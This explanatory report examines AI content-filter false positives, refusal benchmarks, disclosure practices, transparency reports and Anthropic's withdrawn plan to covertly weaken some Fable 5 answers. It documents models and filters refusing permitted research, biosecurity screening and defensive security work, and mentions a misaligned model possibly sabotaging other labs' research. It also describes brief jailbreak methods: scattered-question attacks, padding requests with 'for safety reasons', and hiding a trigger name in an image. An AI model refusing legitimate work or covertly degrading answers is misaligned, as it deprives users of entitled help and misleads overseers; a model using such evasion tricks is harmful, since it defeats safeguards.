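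A false stop harms users much less when the app has fallback. Opus 4.8 scored 95.0% on the licensing exam, and Fable 5 scored 96.6% on the questions it answered. A student using Claude's own app would have lost very little, but one using an app whose developer hadn't set up fallback would have got no answer to about one question in six.

The company Vals AI found the same pattern on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that the filter stopped, and 55.56% when each stop counted as a failure. The 37.6-point gap is the share of questions that the filter stopped and Opus then answered correctly.

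Fallback may help less on longer work. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the filter intervened in about 35% of them. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on tasks where Opus took over. The interrupted tasks may have been harder, which could explain part of the difference.

All these results predate the August update. Running the medical tests again would be a cheap way to check Anthropic's figure of 85%.

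### Blocked logic puzzles

The clearest false positives come from a test using logic puzzles, which have nothing to do with biology or hacking. *EnigmaForge* (Eisner, 2026) gave 25 models puzzles hidden in invented documents, such as shipping records and receipts. Each model received 600 versions and had to work out what the puzzle was before solving it.

Content filters blocked Claude Sonnet 5 on 155 of the 600 puzzles, Opus 5 on 176, Fable 5 on 206 and Fable 5.1 on 585. Claude Haiku 4.5 and several OpenAI models answered all 600. Opus 5 answered some of the puzzles written as prose, but its filter blocked all 120 that gave the logic in formal notation.

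Eisner doesn't identify the cause. Cunningham and colleagues describe a known attack in which someone scatters the pieces of a forbidden question through harmless text and asks the model to put them together. The puzzles may resemble this attack because they also have an unstated question and scattered clues. But a request about a harbour manifest and a crate can't plausibly help anyone build a weapon.

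*Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (Ozelim and Zenil, 2026) reports that safety classifiers lowered Fable 5's score on a harmless test, in which a model infers a hidden program from examples of what the program does. Turning on fallback restored the score.

These tests show that a filter can fail badly on an unusual kind of request. They don't measure how often such failures affect ordinary users, very few of whom ask Claude to solve formal logic puzzles about shipping.

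### Can a filter be strict without being broad?

Some false positives are unavoidable, but companies differ widely in how many they accept. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 sets of three protein-design requests. Within each set, the task stays the same and only the target changes, from an ordinary human protein to one from a serious pathogen and then to a toxin or a protein from a tightly controlled organism. It also includes 15 requests that any careful model should refuse. The researchers sent every request to each of 19 models five times.

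| Model | Refused: ordinary human protein | Refused: toxin or controlled organism | Refused: clearly harmful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.3% |

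Anthropic's refusals of harmless requests more than doubled between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7. Refusals of the riskiest research requests were already at 100% with Opus 4.5. Grok 4.20 refused every clearly harmful request and only 3% of the harmless ones, which suggests that a service can refuse harmful requests without blocking much ordinary research.

This is a good but inconclusive argument against Opus 4.7's settings. RefusalBench doesn't include attempts to trick the filter, and resisting those is one of Anthropic's main reasons for a wide safety margin. Grok might do worse against someone who disguised a harmful request. The test also counts a model's own refusals together with blocks by a separate filter. The researchers work for a company, Applied Scientific Intelligence.

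*SSP-Bench* (2026) found that, across a wider range of topics, models that were better at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a correlation of 0.836. Grok's result in protein design may therefore be an exception.

### Interrupted research, medical and security work

A blocked chat message may delay someone by a minute, but a block during automated work can be much more disruptive. Weidener and colleagues point out that a protein-design program may use a language model to run several steps in sequence. If the model refuses at one step, the program stops and the researcher gets no result.

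Filters can also obstruct people who are trying to prevent the harm the filters are meant to stop. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested whether models could help screen genetic sequences for danger before anyone makes them. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to assess 82.8% of the toxin sequences, which were the most important to examine, and 37.6% of the harmless ones. Opus 4.8 refused 76.4% of the toxin sequences and 6.6% of the harmless ones. Haiku 4.5 didn't refuse any.

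*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) found a similar pattern in requests for help with defending computer systems. Models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening, which means closing off weaknesses before an attack, and 34.3% of those about analysing malicious software. They refused requests containing words such as "exploit" 2.72 times as often as neutral ones. They also refused more often when users explained that they had permission, perhaps because attackers say the same thing. These were the models' own refusals, so a separate filter might behave differently.

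*MobileCybench* (2026) tested how well AI agents find weaknesses in mobile apps, and some of its runs did encounter a separate filter. Anthropic's safeguards interrupted 24 of 96 runs with Opus 4.8 and 42 of 99 with Opus 5. In 31 of those 42 runs, the block was the last event. Runs with two OpenAI models and a Chinese one, which used different agent software, had no such blocks.

Not all of those blocks should be counted as false positives, because an attacker could use the same work. The same caution applies to the newest figure. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control robots, and a filter stopped Claude Fable 5.2 at least once in 42 of 340 laboratory episodes. All 42 came from two hazardous tasks, one of which could lead the robot to mix bleach with hydrochloric acid. That mixture releases chlorine gas, so stopping was probably sensible.

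In ./techtipsy's blog post *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), an engineer describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to look for security flaws in a product the engineer works on. It found one, but a safeguard stopped this legitimate work during the repair. The engineer objected to the wait and the identity check required for an exemption, and finished the job with GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download and run. This is one angry person's account, but it points to a weakness in the case for strict filters. If enough people switch to such models, operators will be unable to monitor the activity they most want to see.

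### The University of Chicago study

The best evidence on how ordinary users experience screening comes from University of Chicago researchers led by Lan Gao, Oscar Chen and Rachel Lee. They read the public policies of 14 popular generative AI tools, then analysed more than a thousand Reddit posts about moderation in such tools, including ChatGPT, Gemini and the image generator Midjourney.

In the posts, users generally agreed that the tools did well at blocking obviously malicious material, such as scams and explicit images. Many of the complaints came from people doing creative work. Novelists couldn't get help with violent scenes in historical or fantasy stories, and the tools blocked artists' requests because a word in them had more than one meaning.

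Users also complained that the same request could pass once and fail the next time, or pass on one account and fail on another. Explanations were usually too general to help them fix the request, and appeals, where available, could take a very long time. Some users had become cautious or stopped using a tool altogether. One described being "afraid of triggering arbitrary warnings, and then just not using it".

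Counts of blocked requests don't include what users leave out because they expect a block. A novelist who cuts a murder scene before asking for help has lost something, but the operator sees only a harmless request that passed. Measured false positives could even fall as users learn which subjects to avoid.

The study can't show how common any of this is, because it had complaints but no count of successful requests to compare them with. People are also more likely to post about a block than about an answer that arrived normally, and Reddit users aren't typical of everyone who uses these tools.

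Reports about Google's Gemini in August 2026 are even weaker evidence. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) collects complaints that followed an app update around 26 August. Users said Gemini had blocked fiction that mentioned blood and treated a question about converting a document to Markdown (a simple text format) as a security risk. The app's rating in Google's store reportedly fell from 4.66 to 3.86 stars.

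The complaints are plausible and resemble the ones in the Chicago study, but nobody tested the old and new versions on the same requests. A fall in ratings could also reflect other changes in the app. The article isn't very careful, either. It gives two dates for one user's report on the filters, and the later one is the day after the article appeared.

### The case for a broad filter

Anthropic doesn't deny that its filters stop harmless work. In Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, Anthropic's head of product management, Dianne Penn, described the company as "deliberately more conservative" at launch.

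One argument for launching Fable 5 with a broad biology filter is that waiting for a more precise one would, according to Anthropic, have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone. Biologists whose questions went to Opus 4.8 missed the improvement but were no worse off than before the launch, and programmers got a better model immediately. This argument is persuasive for a short period but gets weaker the longer the restriction lasts. It also doesn't justify mistakes such as the blocked logic puzzles, which affected models with much narrower rules as well.

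The other argument is that a missed harmful request could do far more damage than a false stop. Suppose, using the numbers from the start of this section, that the operator could replace its filter with a narrower one that catches 950 of the 1,000 harmful requests and wrongly flags 999 (0.1%) of the harmless ones. The broad filter catches 40 more harmful requests but stops 8,991 more harmless ones, or about 225 extra false stops per extra catch. It is worth choosing over the narrower one only if a missed request does more than about 225 times as much damage as a false stop.

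The damage from biological weapons could plausibly be millions of times greater. For an insult or a violent scene in a novel, 225 looks like far too many. An operator therefore can't use the danger of biological weapons to justify a broad filter on fiction.

Even for questions about weapons, the operator has to count only the harm that a block prevents. Most people who ask a dangerous question would never carry out an attack, and some could get the same answer elsewhere, as Anthropic's tests showed for the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report. The case for blocking is much stronger when a model offers help that isn't available anywhere else, as Anthropic believes Fable 5 does in biology.

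An outsider would need several figures to test the company's judgement:

- The number of requests and the number of stops in each category, with session figures alongside.
- The share of stops that reviewers consider harmless, from a random sample. The operator should count deliberate blocks inside the safety margin separately from mistakes.
- The share of harmful requests that the filter misses, including disguised ones, at the threshold the company actually uses.
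- The same results for a narrower setting, to show what the extra false stops achieve.
- How stops are spread among users, since an average can hide a profession that can barely use the service.
- What happens after a stop: whether the user gets a good answer from another model, tries again or leaves.
- How much more a successful attacker could learn from the model than from other models or a search engine.

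Anthropic could work out several of these from records it already has. It keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to find false positives.

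## What do operators tell users and the public about screening?

An operator can tell people about screening at four levels:

1. Existence: the operator checks answers and may stop or change them.
2. Coverage: which subjects the checks cover, and what can happen to an answer.
3. Action: screening acted on this particular answer.
4. Reason: which rule or category was involved, and what in the conversation set it off.

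Suppose a pharmacist asks an assistant about a dangerous drug combination and gets a vague reply. If the pharmacist knows only that the operator filters replies about drugs, they can't tell whether a filter weakened this one or the model couldn't give a better one. A notice whenever a filter changes a reply would settle that, but the pharmacist would also need the reason for the change to argue that the operator had misapplied its own rule.

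An operator can cover the first two levels with one public web page. The other two require a message for each affected answer.

### OpenAI's moderation page

OpenAI clearly discloses that it screens content. Its *Transparency & content moderation* page, last updated on 4 May 2026, lists classifiers, reasoning models, hash-matching and blocklists among its tools. The page refers to the law and to OpenAI's own terms and policies for what these tools look for.

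The page is much less clear about what can happen to an answer. OpenAI's examples of enforcement are closing or limiting accounts, sending warnings, disabling shared content, blocking search results, hiding custom GPTs and removing forum posts. Blocking a search result could change a ChatGPT answer that draws on the web, but none of the examples involves withholding or editing a chat answer, even though OpenAI does withhold answers in Codex. The list isn't meant to be complete, but a reader could easily conclude that moderation affects only accounts and shared material.

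OpenAI "may notify you with details and reasons" after an enforcement action, but it doesn't commit to doing so. Users can appeal if OpenAI acts against them because of their "content or activity", and OpenAI reverses the action if they win. This works well for a closed account, but it's unclear whether a blocked answer counts as enforcement. It's also unclear what reversing a block would involve, since the user would need the model to answer again with the filter corrected.

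OpenAI says on its page about the UK's Online Safety Act that it aims to complete reviews of reports, appeals and complaints within ten business days. That may be soon enough for a deleted forum post, but the pharmacist needs an answer the same afternoon.

There is little independent evidence on how OpenAI handles complaints. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes a 2025 test in which the campaign group's researchers used the account of a fictional 13-year-old in Ireland to report 20 harmful ChatGPT answers. Within two weeks OpenAI had replied once, without identifying which report it was answering. The reports concerned answers that a filter should arguably have stopped, so the test doesn't show how OpenAI handles appeals against blocks.

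### Anthropic's error message and fallback notice

Claude users sometimes see the error "Output blocked by content filtering policy". Most people would probably assume from this that they had asked for something improper.

Anthropic's *Why am I receiving an 'Output blocked by content filtering policy' error?* instead says that these blocks generally come from the company's efforts to stop Claude reproducing existing material, and that they "do not reflect Anthropic's judgments about the propriety of any content". A user who asks for the full text of a software licence could therefore get the error even though the subject is not dangerous.

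Anthropic's explanation is on a help page, not in the error message, so users have to look for it. The word "generally" in the explanation also means there may be other causes. Anthropic invites feedback from people who weren't trying to copy anything but doesn't offer them an appeal. It may warn or suspend users who repeatedly try to get copyrighted text, but it doesn't explain how it distinguishes them from users retrying an innocent request.

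An operator's explanation may not reach people who use its model through another company's product. In *How to turn this off?*, a thread on the support forum for the code editor Cursor, a user of Claude Opus 4.5 posted the same error with the title "Bad request". The reply attributed the error to Claude's "content safety filters".

Copied text is the more likely cause of the "bad request" error. That is the standard name for error code 400, which Anthropic's developer guide lists for failed input and copyright checks. When Anthropic's safety classifiers stop a response, the programmer doesn't get an error. A programmer who believed the forum reply might reword the request to sound less dangerous, which wouldn't help if the problem was copied text.

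Anthropic's fallback notices are better because they show users that the model has switched and which model answered. The model's name is also a clue to the reason, since Anthropic sends different subjects to different models. But few users will know about this routing, and the company could change it at any time.

Even a user who works out the category may not know which text to change, because the classifier also reads files, search results and stored memories. Anthropic asks people to report wrong blocks through "Send feedback" and uses the reports to improve its safeguards, but it doesn't promise to reply or to review the individual block.

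### What developers can see

Developers who call a model directly get more information than most users. Anthropic's guide to refusals includes a sample response from Fable 5, with these main fields:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `id` | A code starting with `msg_` | Identifies this response |
| `model` | `claude-fable-5` | The model that received the request |
| `content` | Empty | The user gets no text |
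| `stop_reason` | `refusal` | A safety classifier declined the request |
| `category` | `cyber` | The policy area was cybersecurity |
| `explanation` | "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm." | A sentence the developer can show to users |
| `input_tokens` | 412 | The length of the request |
| `output_tokens` | 0 | The stop came before the model wrote anything |

This discloses the action taken and part of the reason, but not which words caused the stop or whether they came from the user or a file. The category and explanation can also be empty, which Anthropic describes as normal for refusals that don't fit a named category. Even the developer then learns only that a classifier acted.

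The explanation can also vary. An AWS sample of the same kind of refusal on Amazon's platform refers to "violative cyber content", which sounds like an accusation, whereas "could enable cyber harm" describes a risk. The difference may only mean that the AWS sample is older, since Anthropic warns developers that the wording can change.

Anthropic sends these refusals as successful responses, so a business whose software counts only errors will miss them. If the business submits 10,000 requests in a batch and classifiers refuse 300, all 300 will be marked as succeeded. The business has to search for the word "refusal" to find them.

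Microsoft's Azure service gives developers more detail about the content. In one sample, it reports for each category whether the filter acted and what severity rating it gave the text. A developer can see that an answer was rated mildly hateful but let through, which might be a reason to adjust the settings before the filter starts blocking answers.

In another sample, Microsoft shows a blocked request that its filter rated "safe" for hate. The response names a custom blocklist as the cause, so the developer knows to check that list rather than the classifiers.

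*False Positives in Azure OpenAI Content Filtering*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, shows why this detail is useful. A developer had told a French chatbot to ask users whether they preferred formal or informal address. Azure blocked the sentence and labelled it "Sexual (medium)". The developer could see from the label that the filter was wrong. The label also suggested a fix, because a looser setting would let medium-severity text through. Someone using the finished chatbot might have seen only a stock apology.

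Whether users get any of this information depends on the business that built the application. Anthropic recommends that developers write their own user-friendly refusal messages. A message such as "Let's talk about something else" would leave out both the action taken and the reason for it.

### The names that ChatGPT wouldn't write

In late November 2024, ChatGPT users discovered that the chatbot couldn't write the name "David Mayer". According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, it would begin to answer a question about him, stop partway, erase what it had written and show "I'm unable to produce a response."

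404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported the same problem with the names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley. Users soon reported it with the names of the American news anchor David Faber, the Australian mayor Brian Hood and the Italian lawyer Guido Scorza.

When certain names made ChatGPT stop responding, some users saw the message "There was an error generating a response", which looks like a technical fault. But Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) reported that the same names worked normally in OpenAI's developer tools, and attributed the problem to a hard-coded filter on ChatGPT's output.

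OpenAI first said in general terms that ChatGPT may withhold some information about people to protect their privacy. It later said that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged" the name David Mayer, and it had lifted the block by 3 December. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that the other five names still didn't work. OpenAI told reporters it didn't comment on individual cases.

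Journalists found a likely origin for one of the five blocks. In 2023, Hood threatened to sue because ChatGPT had falsely claimed that he had been to prison for bribery, when he had exposed the misconduct. OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements, and Ars Technica noticed the block on his name in the middle of that year, more than a year before most users heard of such blocks.

The same explanation could fit Turley, whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to a sexual harassment scandal, although he said OpenAI had never contacted him. It fits Zittrain less well. He told The New York Times (*Why Wouldn't ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor's Name?*, 2024) that he didn't know why ChatGPT wouldn't write his name, and he had written on X that he hadn't asked for this. Ars Technica found that ChatGPT would write the name of Mark Walters, who had sued OpenAI for defamation.

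After OpenAI fixed the David Mayer block, the New York Times asked ChatGPT what had gone wrong, and it replied, "I'm not sure what happened there!" A separate filter had stopped the text, so the model had no information about why.

OpenAI may have had a good reason to say little, since confirming that someone had asked for removal would reveal something private about them. But it could have shown a notice such as "A privacy filter stopped this answer" without revealing who had asked for what. That would have spared users a week of guessing, including theories about a member of the Rothschild family with a similar name.

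The secrecy also caused practical problems. A teacher with a pupil called David Mayer couldn't have used ChatGPT to sort a class list and wouldn't have known why. Riley Goodside, an engineer at the data company Scale AI, showed that an attacker could hide the name in faint letters in a picture of an equation. ChatGPT would stop when it read the picture, which would look normal to the user.

### What transparency reports count

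A transparency report could show how often such blocks occur, but the reports from OpenAI and Anthropic mostly count other things.

Anthropic's Transparency Hub reports 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, along with appeals against bans. Together with Anthropic's figures for the previous six months, these show a large change:

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
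| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Successful appeals | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Share that succeeded | 3.3% | 10.6% |

The higher success rate could mean that Anthropic banned more people by mistake, or that its reviewers got better at recognising mistakes. The rate doesn't show how many of the 11.4 million bans were wrong, because people are more likely to appeal a ban they think was a mistake. Applying the 10.6% to all the bans would give about 1.2 million wrong ones, which is probably too high.

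None of these figures counts blocked or altered answers. The appeal process doesn't cover them either, because Anthropic tells people to log in with the banned account to reach the form. Someone whose account still works can only send feedback about a wrongly blocked answer.

The main figures on OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page cover government requests for user data and reports of child abuse material. For content moderation, the page links to the reports the company publishes under the European Union's Digital Services Act.

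OpenAI gives no error rate in the section of its EU report for 2024 headed "Indicators of accuracy and possible rate of error". It reports that a new version of its moderation model scored 42% better on an internal test. The test measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines, across every possible threshold, the share of flagged items that are harmful and the share of harmful items that the model flags. A 42% improvement could mean a rise from 0.50 to 0.71 or from 0.60 to 0.85. Readers could not tell from either score how many harmless items OpenAI flags at the threshold it uses.

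OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains how to read the accompanying spreadsheets. The report covers ChatGPT as a whole, as well as its search feature, custom GPTs, the developer forum and the video generator Sora 1. OpenAI counts warnings to users under a heading for suspension of the service, so a reader could mistake a warning for a suspension. It also counts each action separately, even when several result from the same piece of content. The letter doesn't explain whether withholding or editing an answer counts as an action.

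Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) is more explicit about its limits. Its data cover only the Claude.ai features that fall under the Act. Anthropic describes the classifiers that monitor conversations but presents its built-in protections separately from the moderation it counts. It also says the EU's templates don't always suit a service like Claude.ai.

That complaint is reasonable, because the templates were designed largely for websites that host other people's posts. But they don't prevent a company from publishing a separate count of blocked answers. OpenAI will have stricter duties under the same Act because the European Commission has classified ChatGPT as a very large search engine. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply.

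A company publishes a system card when it releases a model, so the card can contain test results and forecasts but no record of later use. The Fable 5 card's estimate that its hidden limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic was a forecast.

Research papers have provided the most useful figures so far, such as the 0.05% of traffic that Anthropic's newer classifiers flagged in a trial. Neither the papers nor the system cards report whether anyone successfully challenged a block.

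Anthropic evidently has more data on false positives than it publishes. It charges developers for some blocked requests in three categories: biology, AI development and attempts to extract a model's reasoning. In its developer guide, it justifies this by citing "low volumes of false positives" in those categories as of September 2026. Its help page for users says these categories have the lowest false positive rates.

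A small number of mistaken blocks can still be a large share of all blocks. If classifiers block 100 requests in a category and 50 are harmless, the number of mistakes is low but half the blocks are wrong. Anthropic publishes neither figure, so a customer who pays for a blocked request can't check the justification.

### How the 2025 transparency index scores companies

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The average was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. The fall in the average may be partly because the researchers replaced more than half of the questions and made others stricter.

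Five questions cover whether a company discloses who may use its model, which uses it allows, how it enforces its usage policy, how often it does so, and how the policy differs between regions. Anthropic earned all five points, OpenAI three and Meta two. Every company earned the points for permitted users and uses, so these are the easiest parts of a policy to find out about.

Anthropic's perfect score doesn't mean that its users can find out why it blocked an answer. In 2025, Wan and colleagues replaced their questions about whether companies justified enforcement decisions and allowed appeals. A company can presumably earn the point for enforcement statistics by counting banned accounts, as Anthropic does. Microsoft declined to take part and has no score.

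The index also covers the effects of safety measures that companies apply to their models after initial training. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI disclosed how well these measures worked, and none of the 13 companies published enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.

Some social media companies also disclose little about how they govern AI-generated content. Of the 40 platforms that Gao and colleagues studied, just under a third didn't explicitly describe this and relied on their existing moderation policies.

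### What researchers have to guess

Researchers without operators' records have to infer screening from the answers they receive. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* attributes canned refusals to a moderation rule and refusals in varied wording to the model's training. This is a sensible assumption, but it would be wrong for a filter that used a second model to write each refusal. An answer that an operator had edited without telling users might not look like a refusal.

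Changes over time are even harder to interpret. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* repeatedly tested models on political subjects and found that a model's treatment of a subject could vary. The researchers couldn't tell whether the company had changed its policy or updated something else, or whether the model's answers had varied at random.

A dated list of filter changes would help researchers who test these models a lot. Anthropic's help page has one such entry, for an update to Fable's biology classifier on 6 August 2026. The company updated its own apps and developer service that day, and Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms were to follow. A researcher who tested Fable through Amazon the next day might have been testing the old classifier, and would have had no way to know without that note.

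### A minimum record

A user who wants to contest a decision needs a record of it. For the pharmacist's question, it could look like this:

| Item | Example | Why the user needs it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reference and time | Case 4821, 3 March, 14:05 | A reviewer can find the same decision |
| Action | Answer withheld after two paragraphs | The user knows the answer is incomplete |
| Company responsible | The model provider | The user knows whom to ask |
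| Source of the trigger | An uploaded file | The user knows what to change |
| Category | Chemical weapons | The user can explain why it doesn't apply |
| Filter version | Updated 1 March | The user can tell whether a later change fixed the problem |
| Review | A person will reply within two days | The user can get the mistake corrected |

Anthropic's sample response already includes much of this, namely an identifier, the model and the category. The main additions would be the source of the trigger and a review of the individual block. The operator would have to keep the conversation until the review was over, which would reduce users' privacy, so they should be able to choose whether to request a review.

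The strongest objection to giving reasons is that they help attackers. An exact score would be especially useful, because an attacker who sees that changing one word lowers a request's score from 0.9 to 0.8 knows to continue in that direction. A plain "blocked" gives much less guidance. The record above therefore leaves out the score, which a reviewer could see privately. An operator might also have good grounds to withhold the source of the trigger when the subject is weapons, but the grounds are much weaker for song lyrics or a mayor's name.

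Researchers need totals from these records, broken down by action, category, company responsible and filter version. They also need the number of appeals against blocked or altered answers, the number that succeeded and how long each appeal took. They can't calculate an error rate from appeals alone, because many people will rephrase the question or give up instead of appealing.

Reviewers can estimate how often an operator blocks harmless answers by checking a random sample of the blocked ones. Suppose an operator blocks 50,000 answers in a month and independent reviewers examine 400 of them. If they find 120 harmless, the best estimate is that 30% of the blocks were mistakes, with a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points. At one minute per answer, the review would take less than seven hours.

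## What happened when Anthropic limited some answers without telling users?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a 319-page system card. In one passage, the company said that it would deliberately give weaker answers to some requests about building advanced AI, and that the people asking wouldn't know. Anthropic apologised the next day.

### What the limits covered and how they worked

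The limits applied to "frontier LLM development", or work on the most advanced language models. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original passage, which gives as examples pretraining pipelines (which feed a model the text it first learns from), the systems that let thousands of chips train one model together, and the design of the chips.

Suppose an engineer asks why training slows down when a cluster grows from 1,000 chips to 10,000. Fable would still answer, but it might give only general advice and miss the likely cause. Anthropic named three ways to produce that effect:

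- Prompt modification: the operator changes the request before the model reads it, for example by adding an instruction to stay general.
- Steering vectors: the operator adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's internal activations as it writes, which pushes it towards or away from some behaviour. A probe only reads those activations.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning: the operator trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original model unchanged. It can then switch on the extra weights for flagged requests only.

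Anthropic gave these as examples and didn't say which it had used. With any of them, the user would see an ordinary answer under Fable's name.

Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The share could have been much larger for those organisations. If they sent an average amount of traffic, about 30% of their requests would have been affected (0.03 ÷ 0.1). An AI developer that sent ten times the average would have had about 3% affected.

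It also seems hard to weaken a model without causing other problems. The amended version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures. The launched version didn't increase the model's apparent distress, which Anthropic tracks out of concern for its models' welfare, but distress doesn't measure whether the weakened answers were otherwise sound.

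### Why "anti-distillation" is the wrong name

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. The original card lists it, along with cybersecurity and biology, among the subjects where users would see that Anthropic had intervened. Several press reports got this wrong. WinBuzzer (2026) described the hidden limits as "anti-distillation safeguards", and TechBriefly (2026) reported that Anthropic would secretly degrade answers to suspected distillation attempts.

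Someone who collected 100,000 Fable answers to train a copy would therefore have triggered a visible switch to Opus 4.8, while the engineer with the slow cluster, who had no interest in copying Fable, would have received limited answers without being told. Anthropic's developer guide still lists the two cases under separate refusal categories.

Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* made a different mistake, reporting that Fable had quietly sent requests to a less capable model. Anthropic had specifically ruled that out. Fable itself would answer, but with reduced abilities.

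### The objections and the reversal

Researchers began objecting within hours, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called the loss of access "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage". The critics included people who usually side with Anthropic on safety, and at least one former employee. Some users already distrusted the company because earlier in the year it had quietly made changes to Claude Code that developers said made the tool worse.

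On Wednesday 10 June, Anthropic told reporters that it had made the wrong choice. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, credits WIRED's Maxwell Zeff with breaking the story and quotes most of the company's longer explanation. Anthropic said that flagged requests in Claude's apps would switch to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as flagged biology and cybersecurity requests already did. Developers who called the model directly would get a refusal with a reason.

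Anthropic amended the system card on 11 June and recorded the change in a log at the front. The new text describes the visible fallback instead of the hidden methods, but a later section on the model's welfare still mentions that the first version changed Claude's capabilities "at runtime" (while the model was running).

The visible limits were still in place in the autumn. According to Anthropic's current help page, they apply to Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, and flagged requests now go to Opus 5. The page also lists a subject that the June card didn't mention: writing kernels (small programs that run calculations on a chip) for "certain non-standard chips". The help page is better evidence of the limits than the September card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), because the card's summary and introduction discuss safeguards for biology and cybersecurity but not AI development.

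### Do hidden limits stop fewer harmless requests?

Anthropic said it hid the limits because people can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a request until it passes. To catch the reworded versions, the operator has to block a wider range of requests, including more harmless ones. Anthropic said it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release it sooner.

In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi accepts this reasoning and quotes a user who claimed, perhaps jokingly, that Fable would help with their research as long as they wrote "for safety reasons" every six words.

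An evader needs many more attempts to detect a hidden limit than a visible one. If Fable normally solves 80% of a set of programming tasks and the limited version solves 60%, an evader would need about 80 attempts with each of two wordings to have a good chance of detecting the difference, whereas a visible notice would reveal the limit after one. A well-funded laboratory could afford 160 attempts, but it would have to repeat them for every new wording.

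Anthropic didn't publish a false-positive rate for either version, so the number of harmless requests this saved is unknown. In June, it warned that the visible version would produce more false positives at first. By September, it counted AI development among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates. That only compares the filter with Anthropic's others, but it suggests that a visible safeguard doesn't have to stay broad for long. Hiding the limits may have saved Anthropic only a few months of work on the classifier.

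Another problem with the argument is that hiding the safeguard makes the remaining false positives harder for users to report. A student whose coursework triggers the visible safeguard gets an answer from Opus and knows to report the mistake. When Anthropic reversed the policy, it asked users to click thumbs-down on wrong fallbacks and pointed developers to an appeal form. Under the hidden version, the same student would have received a bad answer and had no reason to think there was anything to report. Anthropic would have lost those reports, although it could still have checked a sample of flagged requests itself.

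### Could hidden limits distort research?

Researchers compare models by giving them the same tasks, and they need to know which system they are testing. Visible fallbacks are inconvenient but countable. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of programming tasks, Anthropic reports these scores:

| Model | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Mythos 5, the same model without Fable's extra safeguards | 88.0% |
| Fable 5, which switched to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of trials | 84.3% |
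| Opus 4.8 | 82.7% |

Readers can see that Fable's lower score has a likely explanation other than weaker programming. If Anthropic had hidden the interventions, an outside tester would have seen only the 84.3% score.

The hidden limits would hardly have affected most tests. If they applied to 0.03% of trials, a test with 445 trials would include about 0.13 affected ones on average. The risk was much greater for tests of AI research. FrontierSWE, for example, has 17 long engineering problems, some of which involve designing new methods for training models. Anthropic's description of the limits doesn't make clear whether such a problem would have triggered them, and a tester would have had no way to find out.

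The hidden limits could have distorted safety assessments as well as performance rankings. One danger Anthropic monitors is that AI could speed up AI research too much for people to manage. It gave METR, which tests AI systems, a pre-release version of Mythos 5 to assess this danger. Researchers without such access could test only Fable, and the limits could have made it look less capable of AI research than the underlying model was. They might then have reported that the danger was further away than it was.

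The effects of hidden limits could also be confused with another risk in Anthropic's card, that a misaligned model (one pursuing aims its developer didn't intend) might secretly undermine research at other AI companies. An engineer at one of those companies who found a subtle flaw in Fable's work should treat it as a possible sign of misalignment, but with hidden limits in place, Anthropic's policy might have caused the flaw instead.

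### How suspicious should a user have been?

Critics also argued that once an operator admits to weakening some answers, users have to wonder about every bad one. For most users, that worry would have been unreasonable. Suppose 5% of Fable's answers are poor for ordinary reasons. A million requests would then produce about 50,000 poor answers, compared with 300 that Anthropic has limited. Even if all 300 are poor, the chance that Anthropic limited any given poor answer is only about 0.6%.

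At an organisation with 30% of its requests affected, roughly nine in ten poor answers would be deliberate. Out of 1,000 requests, 300 would be limited, and about 35 of the other 700 would be poor anyway. At the larger AI developer, with 3% affected, about 38% of poor answers would be deliberate.

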